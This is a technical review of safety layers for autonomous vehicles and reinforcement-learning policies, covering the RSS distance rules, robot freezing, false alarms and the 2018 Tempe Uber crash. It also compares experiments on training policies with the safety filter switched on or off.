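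A car that always allowed for ice would stay almost 700 metres behind the car in front, even on a dry summer road. Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets, such as a flat dry motorway at a steady speed, and proving the rule separately for each. The car switches sets as conditions change, and can switch early, for instance before a bridge in near-freezing weather. The proof holds if the car has chosen the right set. That choice remains uncertain, but a developer can test it separately.

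Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can fail when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose a car doing 30 m/s, which can brake at 8 m/s², is behind a lorry doing 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s². If the car takes half a second to respond and doesn't accelerate in that time, the formula requires a gap of 21.25 metres. But the gap shrinks by 23.5 metres before the two speeds match, so a car that starts at the required gap hits the lorry while both are still moving. They add a term for such cases.

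Another way to choose the parameters is to fit them to recorded traffic. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024), which builds a planner on an extended version of RSS, cites several evaluations of the following-distance rule, including one that calibrates it with recordings of everyday driving. This can produce distances that other drivers find normal, but everyday recordings contain little emergency braking, so they are a poor guide to the hardest braking a driver might use. Koopman and colleagues say more generally that it "simply buries the problem" to treat a limit that usually holds as the worst case.

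RSS also assumes a lot about how other people behave. *Vision Zero* (2019), another paper on RSS, says it would eliminate accidents caused by driving decisions if everyone complied with the rules. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) describes it as unrealistic to expect all drivers to always comply. In mixed traffic, the RSS proof therefore doesn't show how often the passengers will be in a crash.

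### Harms the layer was never told to check

A layer can work as designed and still allow harm that its rules don't cover. Tsai and Hariri gave a simulated car faulty instructions, such as to skip a required checkpoint or drive through a restricted area. The car could follow any of these instructions without colliding. Three layers that checked only driving safety detected none of the faults in 108 runs each, though one used its fallback about 50 times per run. The car completed its mission in 40% to 48% of runs with these layers and in 44% with no layer. A layer that also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission detected 59% of the faults and raised the mission completion rate to 73%.

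In ordinary driving, a safety layer may not account for dangers that a person would infer from the surroundings. Koopman's *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* discusses a crash on 23 January 2026, in which a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing a minor injury. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV during drop-off time. Waymo argued that its car braked sooner than a human driver would have. Koopman replies that a careful driver would have slowed down before the child appeared, because of the time, the place and the other children nearby. He doesn't say whether a separate safety layer was involved.

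Whether a car can stop in time depends heavily on its speed before a hazard appears. Suppose a child steps out 12 metres ahead of a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s². From 30 km/h the car stops after about 8.5 metres, but from 50 km/h it hits the child at about 38 km/h. A safety layer that accounts only for visible objects would allow either speed until the child appears.

Koopman and colleagues warn in their 2019 paper that a safety layer would cause permanent gridlock if it assumed that a child might be hidden behind every parked car. They suggest adjusting the layer's caution to the context, so that the car slows to a crawl when a ball rolls into the street but can drive faster on the same street at night. The layer would then use probabilities to decide which rules apply, so the overall guarantee would no longer be absolute.

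### The freezing robot

Excessive caution can come from the safety layer as well as from the reward. In robotics, an extreme form is called the *freezing robot problem*. Trautman and Krause (2010) describe it in *Unfreezing the Robot* for a robot moving through a crowd. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the robot's planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours. Yet Trautman (2013) notes in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a usable path typically exists.

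Trautman and Krause found that neither the individual predictions of where people will go nor their uncertainty has much to do with why a robot freezes in a crowd. Uncertainty does force the robot to keep clear of a large area around each person, and these areas soon fill the available space. But according to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), a robot can freeze even if it predicts everyone's path exactly, because it doesn't account for people making room for it.

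Merging into slow traffic shows why. Suppose traffic is moving at 10 m/s with gaps of 20 metres between cars. With the response time and braking rates from the first motorway calculation, a layer that applies the RSS distance in front and behind needs about 14 metres on each side. With 5 metres for the car itself, the gap must be 33 metres. If the layer correctly predicts that everyone will hold their speed and spacing, it will never find one. A human driver would start to move over, and the driver behind would probably slow down.

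The problem begins well before the robot stops completely. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites one study in which performance was three times worse at densities of 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots froze completely only at 0.55 or above. It describes a self-driving car creeping across a junction as a milder case of the same problem.

The remedy that follows from Trautman and Krause's result is to model how people and the robot adapt to each other. In a safety layer, however, this adds an assumption about other people that may be false. If a car moves over expecting the driver behind to slow down, and the driver doesn't, the gap is too small. The layer can reduce this risk by letting the car edge over only while it can still return to its own lane. *Frozone* (2020) aims to make freezing rarer in crowds of up to one person per square metre without assuming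 that people will cooperate, but acknowledges that avoiding freezing completely in denser crowds is difficult.

### False alarms and rear-end collisions

A safety layer can also intervene needlessly because of measurement errors. A layer that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million wrongly rejects a safe action, the layer intervenes needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, this happens about 360 times a day. If a real emergency arises once in 1,000 hours, there are about 36 needless interventions for every useful one.

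This calculation treats each false alarm as a separate event. But a misleading reflection may last for several checks in a row, and then the same error rate produces fewer but longer interventions. The length matters because braking for a tenth of a second only causes a jolt, while a full emergency stop can cause a crash.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s with another car 20 metres behind it, and the safety layer needlessly brakes at 8 m/s² to a stop. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes just as hard, but hits the car in front with a speed difference of about 43 km/h. If the car in front had slowed at 3 m/s², the driver behind could have avoided the collision by braking at about 3.5 m/s². Under RSS, the driver behind is responsible for keeping enough distance, but that doesn't prevent the collision.

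Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring a danger to persist over several checks before the layer acts. This filters out brief errors but also delays the response to real dangers. At motorway speed, a car travels 30 metres during a one-second delay.

### The Tempe crash

Uber had built a one-second delay of this kind into the test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the car did:

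| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects her and classifies her as a vehicle. The car is doing 71 km/h. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each change discards the record of her earlier movement, so the system can't predict that she is crossing. |
| 1.2 s | The system recognizes that a collision is imminent and begins a one-second period in which it suppresses braking. |
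| 0.2 s | The period ends. The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown. |
| 0 s | The car hits her at about 63 km/h. |

Uber told the investigators that it suppressed braking because it was concerned that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within those limits, and not just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. Uber relied on the human operator to step in, but she was streaming a video on her phone, and the system gave her no alert when the delay began.

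Uber's limits on braking were a weakness in addition to the delay. In a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking at once but within those limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 63 to about 56 km/h, because the braking force would have built up so slowly. With the faster build-up of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h.

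The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off during automated driving. This was the more independent safety layer, because it came from another company and used its own sensors. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 16 km/h in the other three. These simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

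The Los Angeles Times (2018) quoted the NTSB's preliminary report as saying that emergency braking was off while the car was under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The final report gives a different reason for switching off the Volvo system. Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the car's brake unit had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both sent them. So the pressure to avoid false alarms explains the one-second delay, but not the loss of Volvo's braking.

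The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's inadequate safety management was one of the contributing factors. It accepted that a brief delay could make technical sense in a system still under development. But it concluded that Uber had increased the risk by designing the system not to brake in emergencies when a crash was unavoidable, and by switching off Volvo's braking without fully replacing it. Each decision left more to the operator, and Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier.

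The case shows how false alarms can lead a developer to weaken a layer. Engineers see needless braking every week of testing, but they may not see the danger of a delay until somebody is in front of the car. One crash of a prototype can't show how common this is. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision, and worked with Volvo so that both systems could run together. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop.

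Uber's records also list 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated driving. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't link these rear-end crashes to hard braking, so they don't show that a stricter safety layer would have caused more of them.

### Can the policy's confidence set the strictness?

If one fixed setting is either too strict or too weak, the layer could vary its strictness. In October 2026, Borquez and Fisac proposed a filter that is strict when the policy is in an unfamiliar situation and permissive when the situation resembles the policy's training.

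The filter is a control barrier function that runs in discrete steps. It limits how much of the safety margin h the car may use up in one step:

h(next) − h(now) ≥ −γ h(now)

A γ of 0.08 lets the margin shrink by at most 8% per step, and a γ of 0.55 by at most 55%. The confidence signal comes from an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress the policy's sensor readings and restore them. It restores familiar readings well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large restoration error means low confidence and moves γ towards 0.08.

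Borquez and Fisac tested the method on simulated small-scale racing cars. The policy had trained on tracks with gentle left-hand corners, but the test tracks had sharp corners, including right-hand ones. For some laps, they also reduced the tyres' grip from 1.05 to 0.6 without giving the filter the new value. Without the filter, the policy crashed in 45 of 60 laps with normal grip and in all 60 with low grip.

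| Filter | Normal grip: crashes | Normal grip: lap time | Low grip: crashes | Low grip: lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always strict (γ = 0.08) | 0 of 60 | 31.4 s | 0 of 60 | 31.3 s |
| Always permissive (γ = 0.55) | 0 of 60 | 30.4 s | 10 of 60 | 31.9 s |
| Set by confidence | 0 of 60 | 30.2 s | 0 of 60 | 30.8 s |

A safety layer is useful because it doesn't depend on the policy being right, and this design keeps that independence as long as the filter's own assumptions hold. High confidence can make the filter more permissive but can't switch it off. The safety proof holds for every permitted value of γ, so the car stays safe even if the confidence signal is completely wrong.

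Outside those assumptions, the design gives up some independence. Extra margin helps only if confidence is low where the filter's model is wrong. The autoencoder can't detect grip, but it worked in this test because the sharp corners were both unfamiliar to the policy and the places where low grip mattered most. On a familiar road with black ice, confidence would stay high and the filter would stay at its permissive setting, under which the car crashed in 10 of 60 low-grip laps. The policy and the layer would then both rely on the road being as usual.

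The benefit over the strict filter was also small, at 0.5 seconds a lap with low grip and 1.2 seconds with normal grip. Borquez and Fisac call the results preliminary. The benefit might be larger in city traffic, where a strict layer can leave a car unable to merge. A developer could limit the loss of independence by making sure the most permissive setting would be acceptable without any confidence signal. The signal could then only add margin.

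## Should the policy be trained with the safety layer switched on?

A developer who wants both a learned policy and a safety layer can add the layer just before the policy goes on the road, or have it check the policy's actions throughout training. The evidence leans towards training with the layer on. But a policy trained this way may drive very badly if the layer ever fails. The usual remedy is to penalise the policy each time the layer intervenes, which brings back the trade-off between safety and progress.

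### Adding the layer after training

A policy trained without the safety layer learns what happens when the car carries out every action it proposes. Suppose it has learned to speed up behind a lorry before pulling out to pass. In simulation, this manoeuvre scores 10 points, while hanging back and waiting for a longer gap scores 6. On the road, the safety layer blocks the pass. The car is now too close to the lorry and too fast, so it has to brake, and the attempt scores only 3. The policy keeps choosing to speed up because the layer never blocked the pass in training. A policy trained with the layer on would have learned to hang back.

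The car may also repeat the mistake. Once it has dropped back, the policy speeds up again and the layer brakes again. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls this "chattering" and cites earlier studies of control systems that reported it. Interventions can also put the car in situations that the policy rarely saw in training, where its choices are less reliable.

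Adding the layer late has advantages too. The policy has experienced crashes in simulation and learned to avoid at least some of them by itself. The developer can improve the layer without retraining the policy, and training runs faster without the checks. If each check takes 10 milliseconds, checking 300 million training steps takes about 35 days of processor time, although many processors can share the work.

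### When the layer costs nothing in the long run

A common worry about training with a layer is that it permanently limits how well the policy can perform. Oh and colleagues prove that it doesn't have to. Their theorem is about a *perfect* layer, which meets two requirements:

- Every action it passes on leaves the car in a state from which it can stay safe forever.
- It never changes an action that already does so.

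Let φ(s, a) be the action the car carries out when the policy proposes a in state s. During training, every proposal passes through φ. If the trained policy comes within ε of the best possible score under these conditions, then on the road the policy and the layer together achieve

V(s) ≥ V*_safe(s) − ε

V(s) is their expected total reward from state s, and V*_safe(s) is the highest expected total any driver could achieve without ever risking a failure. As training brings ε closer to zero, the reward lost by using the layer shrinks to zero.

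The proof relies on the fact that a perfect layer turns the set of all possible proposals into exactly the set of safe actions. Picking the best proposal is then the same as picking the best safe action:

max over all a of Q(s, φ(s, a)) = max over safe a of Q(s, a)

where Q is the expected total reward after an action. This is true in every state, so the best achievable totals are also equal.

The theorem requires every training drive to start in a state from which the car can stay safe. The rewards must be bounded, and the way traffic responds to the car must not change over time. The layer must be perfect and unchanging, and the car must use the same one on the road. The learning algorithm also has to get close to the best score, and the theorem doesn't cover how long that takes.

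No layer on a public road is perfect. In the lorry example, the reachable-set check required a gap of 399 metres in case the oncoming driver accelerated hard. If that driver held a steady speed, 350 metres would be just enough. A policy trained with this layer can learn to make the best use of gaps above 399 metres, but training can't recover the overtakes that the layer wrongly rejects. The theorem also doesn't apply where no state is safe against everything another driver might do.

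Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated two-wheeled robot. In one task it had to reach a goal while avoiding pillars and walls, and in the other it had to circle quickly inside a square wall. Their better layer simulated the proposed action followed by a learned fallback, and accepted the action if the robot came to a safe stop within 100 steps. With this layer, the robot had no safety violations during training in either task across five runs. In the goal task, it eventually scored as well as a robot trained without a layer, and in the circling task it scored better.

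The count of zero covers only policy training, which took 100,000 steps for one task and 150,000 for the other. It excludes the 2 million simulator steps used to learn the fallback. The robot faced no moving traffic, and stopping was always safe. The experiment therefore supports the theorem in conditions much easier than those on a road.

Training with the safety layer on may be faster, because the policy wastes less time on actions that end in a crash. Krasowski reports that policies trained with verified actions typically learned at least as fast as policies that learned about safety through the reward.

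### What the learner records

After each step, the learning algorithm records the state, the action, the reward and the next state, and it adjusts the policy using these records. An intervention creates a complication, because the policy proposed one action and the car carried out another. Suppose the policy proposes accelerating at 1 m/s² behind the lorry, and the layer makes the car brake at 1 m/s² instead. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe four ways to record this:

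| Record | What the policy learns |
|---|---|
| The proposed action | Proposing acceleration here leads to gentle braking and a safe gap |
| The executed action | Braking at 1 m/s² here leads to a safe gap |
| The proposed action, with a penalty | Proposing acceleration here is a bad idea |
| Both the executed action and the penalized proposal | Braking is safe and proposing acceleration is a bad idea |

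Recording the proposed action is accurate while the layer is on, because proposing acceleration does lead to braking when the layer intervenes. It also fits the theorem, which treats the layer as part of the policy's environment. But if the layer replaces every unsafe proposal with the same action, unsafe proposals to accelerate at 1 m/s² and at 3 m/s² have the same result. Training then does not favor the milder proposal or discourage unsafe ones.

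Recording the executed action gives the policy correct information about braking but none about the proposed action that made the safety layer intervene. It also causes problems for *on-policy* algorithms, which assume that every recorded action came from the current policy. *Off-policy* algorithms, such as deep Q-networks, can learn from actions the policy did not choose.

Krasowski and colleagues compared these records on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a drone steady in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms and ran each configuration ten times. In the drone task, the penalized proposal gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, whether the layer replaced unsafe actions or moved them to the nearest safe one. Its average reward was higher than that of policies trained without a layer. Recording the executed action helped when the layer chose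 the nearest safe action but hurt when it substituted a different one. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that a replacement action is usually further from what the policy would have chosen, which makes it a poor example for an on-policy algorithm to learn from.

They also compared three of the forms of intervention described earlier, recording the proposed action without a penalty. All three prevented every safety violation. On average, replacing unsafe actions with a random safe one gave better results and needed fewer interventions than moving to the nearest safe action or removing unsafe options beforehand.

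This is partly because the nearest safe action usually lies on the edge of the safe range. Several such actions in a row can leave the policy with very few safe options, and a small rounding error can leave the calculation with no solution. Removing unsafe options worked well when the policy chose from a list. But for continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues' method needed a box-shaped safe range centred on the full range of actions, so it may have excluded many safe actions.

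This ranking may not apply to driving. A drone can recover from a random safe action, but a car that picked its braking at random would be uncomfortable to ride in and hard for other drivers to predict. Krasowski and colleagues found that a fixed fallback with a penalty was also among the best methods, which would suit a car better. They cite one driving study (Brosowsky et al., 2021), in which a cruise controller learned slightly faster when the layer removed unsafe options than when it chose the nearest safe action.

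### A policy that depends on its layer

If the layer prevents every crash in training, the crash penalty never applies, and the policy doesn't learn to avoid crashes by itself. Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, measured this effect by training policies with a control barrier function as the safety layer, then switching it off. The policies steered and accelerated a simulated car among vehicles recorded on German motorways.

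Wang also trained a policy with an extra reward term, which subtracted points in proportion to the size of each correction:

r_safe = −50 × (steering correction / maximum) − 50 × (acceleration correction / maximum)

The table shows the results on test scenarios that the policies had not trained on.

| Training | Layer during the test | Collisions | Off-road | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
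| Without the layer | Off | 3.07% | 0.70% | 83.36% |
| With the layer | On | 0% | 0% | 93.22% |
| With the layer | Off | 29.27% | 18.85% | 47.74% |
| With the layer and the correction penalty | On | 0% | 0% | 88.11% |
| With the layer and the correction penalty | Off | 4.33% | 0.34% | 89.95% |

When the safety layer was switched off, the policy that had trained with it but without a correction penalty collided in more than a quarter of the scenarios, almost ten times as often as the policy that had trained without a layer. The collision rate of an earlier lane-changing policy that Wang helped develop also rose, from 0% to 23%, when its layer was switched off. The correction penalty removed most of this dependence on the layer, but it did not make the policy clearly safer on its own than ordinary training with a crash penalty. In a second simulator, where the other vehicles react to the car,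 the collision rates without a layer were 0.77% after training with the correction penalty and 0.89% after ordinary training.

A policy's dependence on the layer matters even if nobody plans to switch the layer off. As in the warehouse robot example, a layer can miss an obstacle without reporting an error, and then only the policy can prevent the crash. Suppose the layer fails to stop one dangerous action in a thousand, and that the collision rates without the layer roughly measure how often each policy proposes such an action. The policy trained without the correction penalty would then crash in about 0.03% of drives and the one trained with it in about 0.004%, a roughly sevenfold difference even though the layer is equally reliable in both cars.

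Neither Wang nor Oh and colleagues tested a policy trained without the layer and then run with it. Their results show that training with the layer on can work well, but not how much performance a developer loses by adding it only after training.

### The price of an intervention

Penalizing interventions means adding another safety term to the reward, so the designer again has to choose a weight:

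reward = progress − λ × interventions

With Wang's numbers, such a term can have a large effect. The car earns 5 points for each metre it gets closer to its goal along the road. If the layer constantly corrects the acceleration by a tenth of its maximum, the car loses 5 points per step, or 125 points per second at the dataset's 25 steps a second. This cancels out what the car earns by approaching its goal at 25 m/s. After eight seconds, the total loss is 1,000 points, the same as the penalty for a collision.

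With the layer on, the correction penalty's effect on progress depended on the traffic. It lowered the share of cars that reached their goal from 93.22% to 88.11% on the recorded motorways, but raised it from 68.78% to 82.42% in the simulator with reactive traffic.

Penalizing interventions is less dangerous than penalizing crashes. If the penalty λ is too low, the policy relies on the layer more often, but the layer still stops the unsafe actions. The variance argument is also much weaker here, because interventions happen often enough for the policy to learn from them.

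However, the policy also learns to avoid interventions that weren't necessary. Suppose the layer requires the 79-metre motorway gap calculated earlier. The penalty for an intervention is the same whether or not the car ahead is about to brake. To avoid it, the policy might stay 90 metres back, so that small changes in speed never bring it within 79 metres. It then adds its own margin to one that was already cautious.

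### An early test at blind junctions

*Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues, 2021) studied this trade-off in simulation. The car had to cross or merge at junctions where parked vehicles or other obstacles hid part of the traffic. Every 0.3 seconds, the policy chose one of three levels of jerk, which made the acceleration rise, fall or stay the same.

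The layer checked each choice against the worst case:

- A hidden vehicle is coming at top speed from the nearest point that the car can't see.
- Every visible vehicle on a crossing lane is accelerating to top speed, and its measured position and speed are wrong by three standard deviations.
- The vehicle ahead, with the same measurement errors, is braking to a stop.

The layer simulated the situation until the next decision. It accepted the policy's action if, at that point, the car could still stop before the crossing lanes or clear the junction in time. Otherwise, it carried out an emergency manoeuvre with up to about three times the maximum jerk the policy could choose.

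The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −λ for an unsafe proposal and 0 otherwise. An unsafe proposal also ended the training run. Kamran and colleagues couldn't record the executed action, because the emergency manoeuvre was not one of the policy's three options. The policy therefore learned that the proposal was bad, but not what happened after the intervention.

Under this reward, λ sets how much risk of an intervention the policy will accept. Suppose that going now is worth 0.9 after discounting if it succeeds, and that waiting is worth 0.8. If going now leads to an intervention with probability q, its expected score is 0.9(1 − q) − λq, so the policy should go whenever

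q < 0.1/(0.9 + λ)

The policy will accept a 10% chance of an intervention if λ is 0.1, about 5% if λ is 1, and less than 1% if λ is 10. Kamran and colleagues set λ to 1 and didn't test other values. They cite a 2020 study by Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer of an aircraft autopilot, in which higher penalties made the policy more conservative and lower penalties made it faster but led to more interventions.

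Instead of adjusting λ, they trained a network to predict the whole range of possible scores for each action. The car chose the action with the best CVaR, the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. An operator can change α after training, so a single network can drive cautiously at a low α and faster at a high one. They compared this method with an ordinary deep Q-network, which predicts only averages, and with a rule that always picked the fastest action the safety layer allowed. All three drove with the safety layer on.

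The table gives the average crossing time and the interference. Interference is the sum of the squared emergency jerks per run, so one step at the maximum emergency jerk counts as 25. The noise figure is the standard deviation of the error in measured distance, which grew in proportion to distance.

| Policy | No noise, 30% of drivers yield | 2 m noise, 30% yield | 2 m noise, 70% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
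| CVaR, α chosen for speed | 9.8 s, 25.0 | 8.8 s, 43.1 | 9.9 s, 33.3 |
| CVaR, α chosen for comfort | 11.7 s, 10.0 | 11.1 s, 25.5 | 12.2 s, 18.8 |
| Deep Q-network | 20.0 s, 10.8 | 21.4 s, 14.2 | 21.3 s, 20.1 |
| Fastest safe action | 7.7 s, 83.6 | 7.8 s, 92.3 | 7.7 s, 103.1 |

None of the policies had a collision in training or in the 30 test scenarios. Kamran and colleagues report that the CVaR policy was on average 8 seconds faster than the deep Q-network and needed 83% less interference than the rule. They describe its crossing times as only slightly longer than the rule's, but the times were 43% to 57% longer when α was chosen for comfort. They also picked the best values of α after seeing the test results, which makes the CVaR policy look somewhat better than it would be in use.

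The absence of collisions is mainly evidence about the layer. The simulator capped measurement errors at three standard deviations, the largest error the layer allowed for. Errors on a real road can be larger.

The deep Q-network took about twice as long to cross as the CVaR policy. Both policies trained on the same reward, including the intervention penalty, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the difference. At α = 1, the CVaR policy maximizes the average score, just as a deep Q-network does, and it became faster as α increased. This suggests that the deep Q-network was slow because it had learned less well, rather than because waiting was the best choice under this reward.

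Sensor noise increased interference with the CVaR policy. With α chosen for comfort and 30% of drivers yielding, interference rose from 10.0 without noise to 25.5 with 2 metres of noise, which was twice the training noise level. Kamran and colleagues tested noise of up to 5 metres and found that lowering α reduced the interference. The deep Q-network needed little interference at any noise level, but it remained slow. The rule always needed a lot because it never planned ahead to avoid an emergency manoeuvre.

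### Blending in the safe action gradually

A layer that switches abruptly between the policy and the fallback gives the policy little to learn from. While the fallback is in control, changing the proposal makes no difference to what the car does. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (published in June 2026) proposes a method called AutoSafe, which mixes the two actions instead:

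executed action = (1 − w) × proposed action + w × safe action

w = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1)/(e^p − 1)

Here m is the safety margin, scaled so that 1 is clearly safe and 0 is the boundary. The number p controls how late the layer steps in, and the method learns it along with the policy. For example, suppose p is 5, the policy wants to accelerate at 1 m/s², and the safe action is to brake at 4 m/s²:

| Safety margin m | Weight w of the safe action | What the car does |
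|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Accelerates at 1 m/s² |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | Accelerates at 0.6 m/s² |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | Brakes at 0.1 m/s² |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | Brakes at 2 m/s² |
| 0 | 1 | Brakes at 4 m/s² |

At a margin of 0.3, proposing 1 m/s² less acceleration still lowers the car's actual acceleration by 0.78 m/s², so the policy can learn which proposals work better. The mixing also reduces the random variation in the policy's exploration, so the car is less likely to cross the boundary by accident. If the monitor detects an imminent violation, the safe action fully replaces the policy's proposal.

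The paper compares AutoSafe with a version of Simplex that switches abruptly. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, regulating blood glucose, flying a drone to a goal and steering a four-legged robot over uneven ground. The table shows the average score and its standard deviation over five runs, and the average number of safety violations.

| Task | Abrupt switching: score | Violations | Blending: score | Violations |
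|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 384.5 ± 127.9 | 0 | 477.7 ± 2.5 | 0 |
| Blood glucose | −124.0 ± 4.1 | 0 | −131.2 ± 3.7 | 0 |
| Drone | 17.5 ± 10.7 | 50 | 740.8 ± 27.2 | 0 |
| Four-legged robot | 1,880.5 ± 461.8 | 0.2 | 2,015.2 ± 757.7 | 0 |

Blending had a large advantage over abrupt switching only for the drone. For the four-legged robot, the difference in scores was small compared with the variation between runs, and abrupt switching scored slightly better on blood glucose.

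In a further test with the cart and pole, abrupt switching caused problems when the fallback and the task had different target positions. The fallback always steered the cart to the centre of its track, while the task was to hold it at the centre or 10 or 20 centimetres to one side. With the target off centre, abrupt switching stopped reducing the number of interventions after about 20,000 steps. With blending, the policy continued to rely less on the fallback over time. A similar conflict arises in a car when the policy would overtake and the fallback would stop.

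None of these tasks involves traffic, and the paper acknowledges that moving obstacles may require changes to the layer. Blending two actions can also be worse than either of them. If the policy proposes finishing the pass and the fallback is to drop back behind the lorry, a mixture of the two could keep the car alongside the lorry in the oncoming lane. The method guarantees that the mixture is within the car's physical limits, but not that it is safe. The method is better suited to following another vehicle, where any level of braking between the proposal and the fallback is a sensible compromise.

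## What do experiments show when the designs are compared?

Several research groups have trained policies with and without a safety layer in the same simulator. Layers that calculate the worst case prevented collisions that reward penalties did not, though in one study the car then rarely reached its destination. Layers that learn from data what is dangerous did less well, and in one driving benchmark most methods that handled safety only in training were clearly safer than they were. The best results for training alone come from an experiment that used self-play on a far larger scale and didn't include a safety layer.

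### A learned layer against a penalty zone

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) compared a safety layer with reward penalties on four simple tasks, none of which involved driving. In two tasks, the policy set a ball's velocity to follow a target that jumped to a new place every two seconds. In the other two, it fired a spaceship's engines to reach a target between walls. An attempt ended if the ball left its area or the spaceship touched a wall.

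Their layer learns how actions change a *safety signal* c, such as how close the ball is to a wall. Before training the policy, they recorded 1,000 attempts with random actions and fitted a small neural network g to the data, so that

c(next) ≈ c(now) + g(s) · u

where s is the state and u is the action. In any given state, the predicted signal changes in proportion to the action. This makes it easy to calculate the smallest correction that keeps the signal below a limit C:

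λ = max(0, (c + g · u_nom − C)/(g · g))

u = u_nom − λg

Suppose the ball is at 0.85 on a line from 0 to 1, and the limit is 0.9. The network estimates that each unit of velocity will move the ball by 0.1 before the next decision, and the policy proposes a velocity of 1. The predicted position is 0.95, so λ is 0.05/0.01 = 5, and the layer reduces the velocity to 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which brings the ball to the limit. The formula assumes that only one limit matters at a time, but this caused no trouble in these tasks, even in corners, where two walls are close.

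Dalal and colleagues also trained policies with a penalty zone along the walls instead of a safety layer. They tried six zone widths and trained ten policies with each. At every width, a significant share of attempts ended at a wall. The best width differed between tasks, and they found no pattern that would help a designer choose it.

With the safety layer, none of the ten training runs on any task had a violation. The policies also learned faster. The spaceship learned its tasks only with the layer, because it earned points only at the target and otherwise kept hitting the walls before it got there.

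However, the penalty may have been badly chosen. Dalal and colleagues varied the width of the penalty zone near the walls but not the size of the penalty. The spaceship earned 1,000 points for reaching the target and lost 1,000 for being in the zone, apparently at every step, so two steps there outweighed the reward for success. Hitting a wall ended the attempt and stopped the penalties, so crashing may have been the better option.

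The tasks also suited a layer that looks only one step ahead, because the walls didn't move and the ball could change direction almost at once. To allow for inertia, the layer began correcting the ball 0.1 units from the edge and the spaceship 0.05 units from a wall. By the earlier calculation, a car at 30 m/s would need more than 112 metres to stop.

In one experiment, varied data mattered more to the safety layer's performance than low prediction error. When each recorded attempt repeated a single random action, the network's predictions were more accurate, but the layer worked less well. Prediction accuracy alone is therefore an unreliable test of such a layer.

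### The learned layer in simulated traffic

*SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of this layer on two driving tasks. In SpeedLimit, a small race car earned points for driving along an avenue but was supposed to stay below 1.5 m/s. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the car had to follow a route through traffic twice as dense as in the original benchmark. A step counted as unsafe if the car collided or was off the road.

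They compared the layer with four other methods. Recovery RL is also a kind of safety layer, in which a second policy, trained only to reduce risk, takes over when a learned risk estimate exceeds a threshold. The other three methods, which act only during training, include the Lagrangian method described earlier. Feasible Actor-Critic learns a different safety weight for each state. Exact Penalty Optimization, which Zhang and colleagues developed, uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the predicted future cost is over the limit.

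| Method | SpeedLimit: unsafe steps per drive | SpeedLimit: reward | MetaDrive: unsafe steps per drive | MetaDrive: reached destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety layer | 76.3 | 652 | 12.9 | 73% |
| Recovery RL | 187.1 | 624 | 14.2 | 78% |
| Lagrangian | 7.3 | 566 | 9.2 | 74% |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 7.8 | 632 | 3.3 | 68% |
| Exact Penalty Optimization | 5.4 | 685 | 4.3 | 73% |

On SpeedLimit, the layer had about ten times as many unsafe steps as the methods that act only in training. The layer broke the limit at least 15% of the time and Recovery RL at least 37%, based on the figures in the table and the maximum of 500 steps per drive. Zhang and colleagues give a rate of about 10% for both. In MetaDrive, two of the three training methods were clearly safer than the layer. The Lagrangian method's results varied so much between runs that its advantage over the layer is uncertain.

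Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the layer's linear model and its failure to look more than one step ahead. The safety signal probably contributed too. Dalal and colleagues used distances, which shrink as the ball approaches a wall, but Zhang and colleagues used a signal that was 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, so it gave no warning until the car had broken the limit. Their layer also had to learn its model while the policy was training, instead of beforehand.

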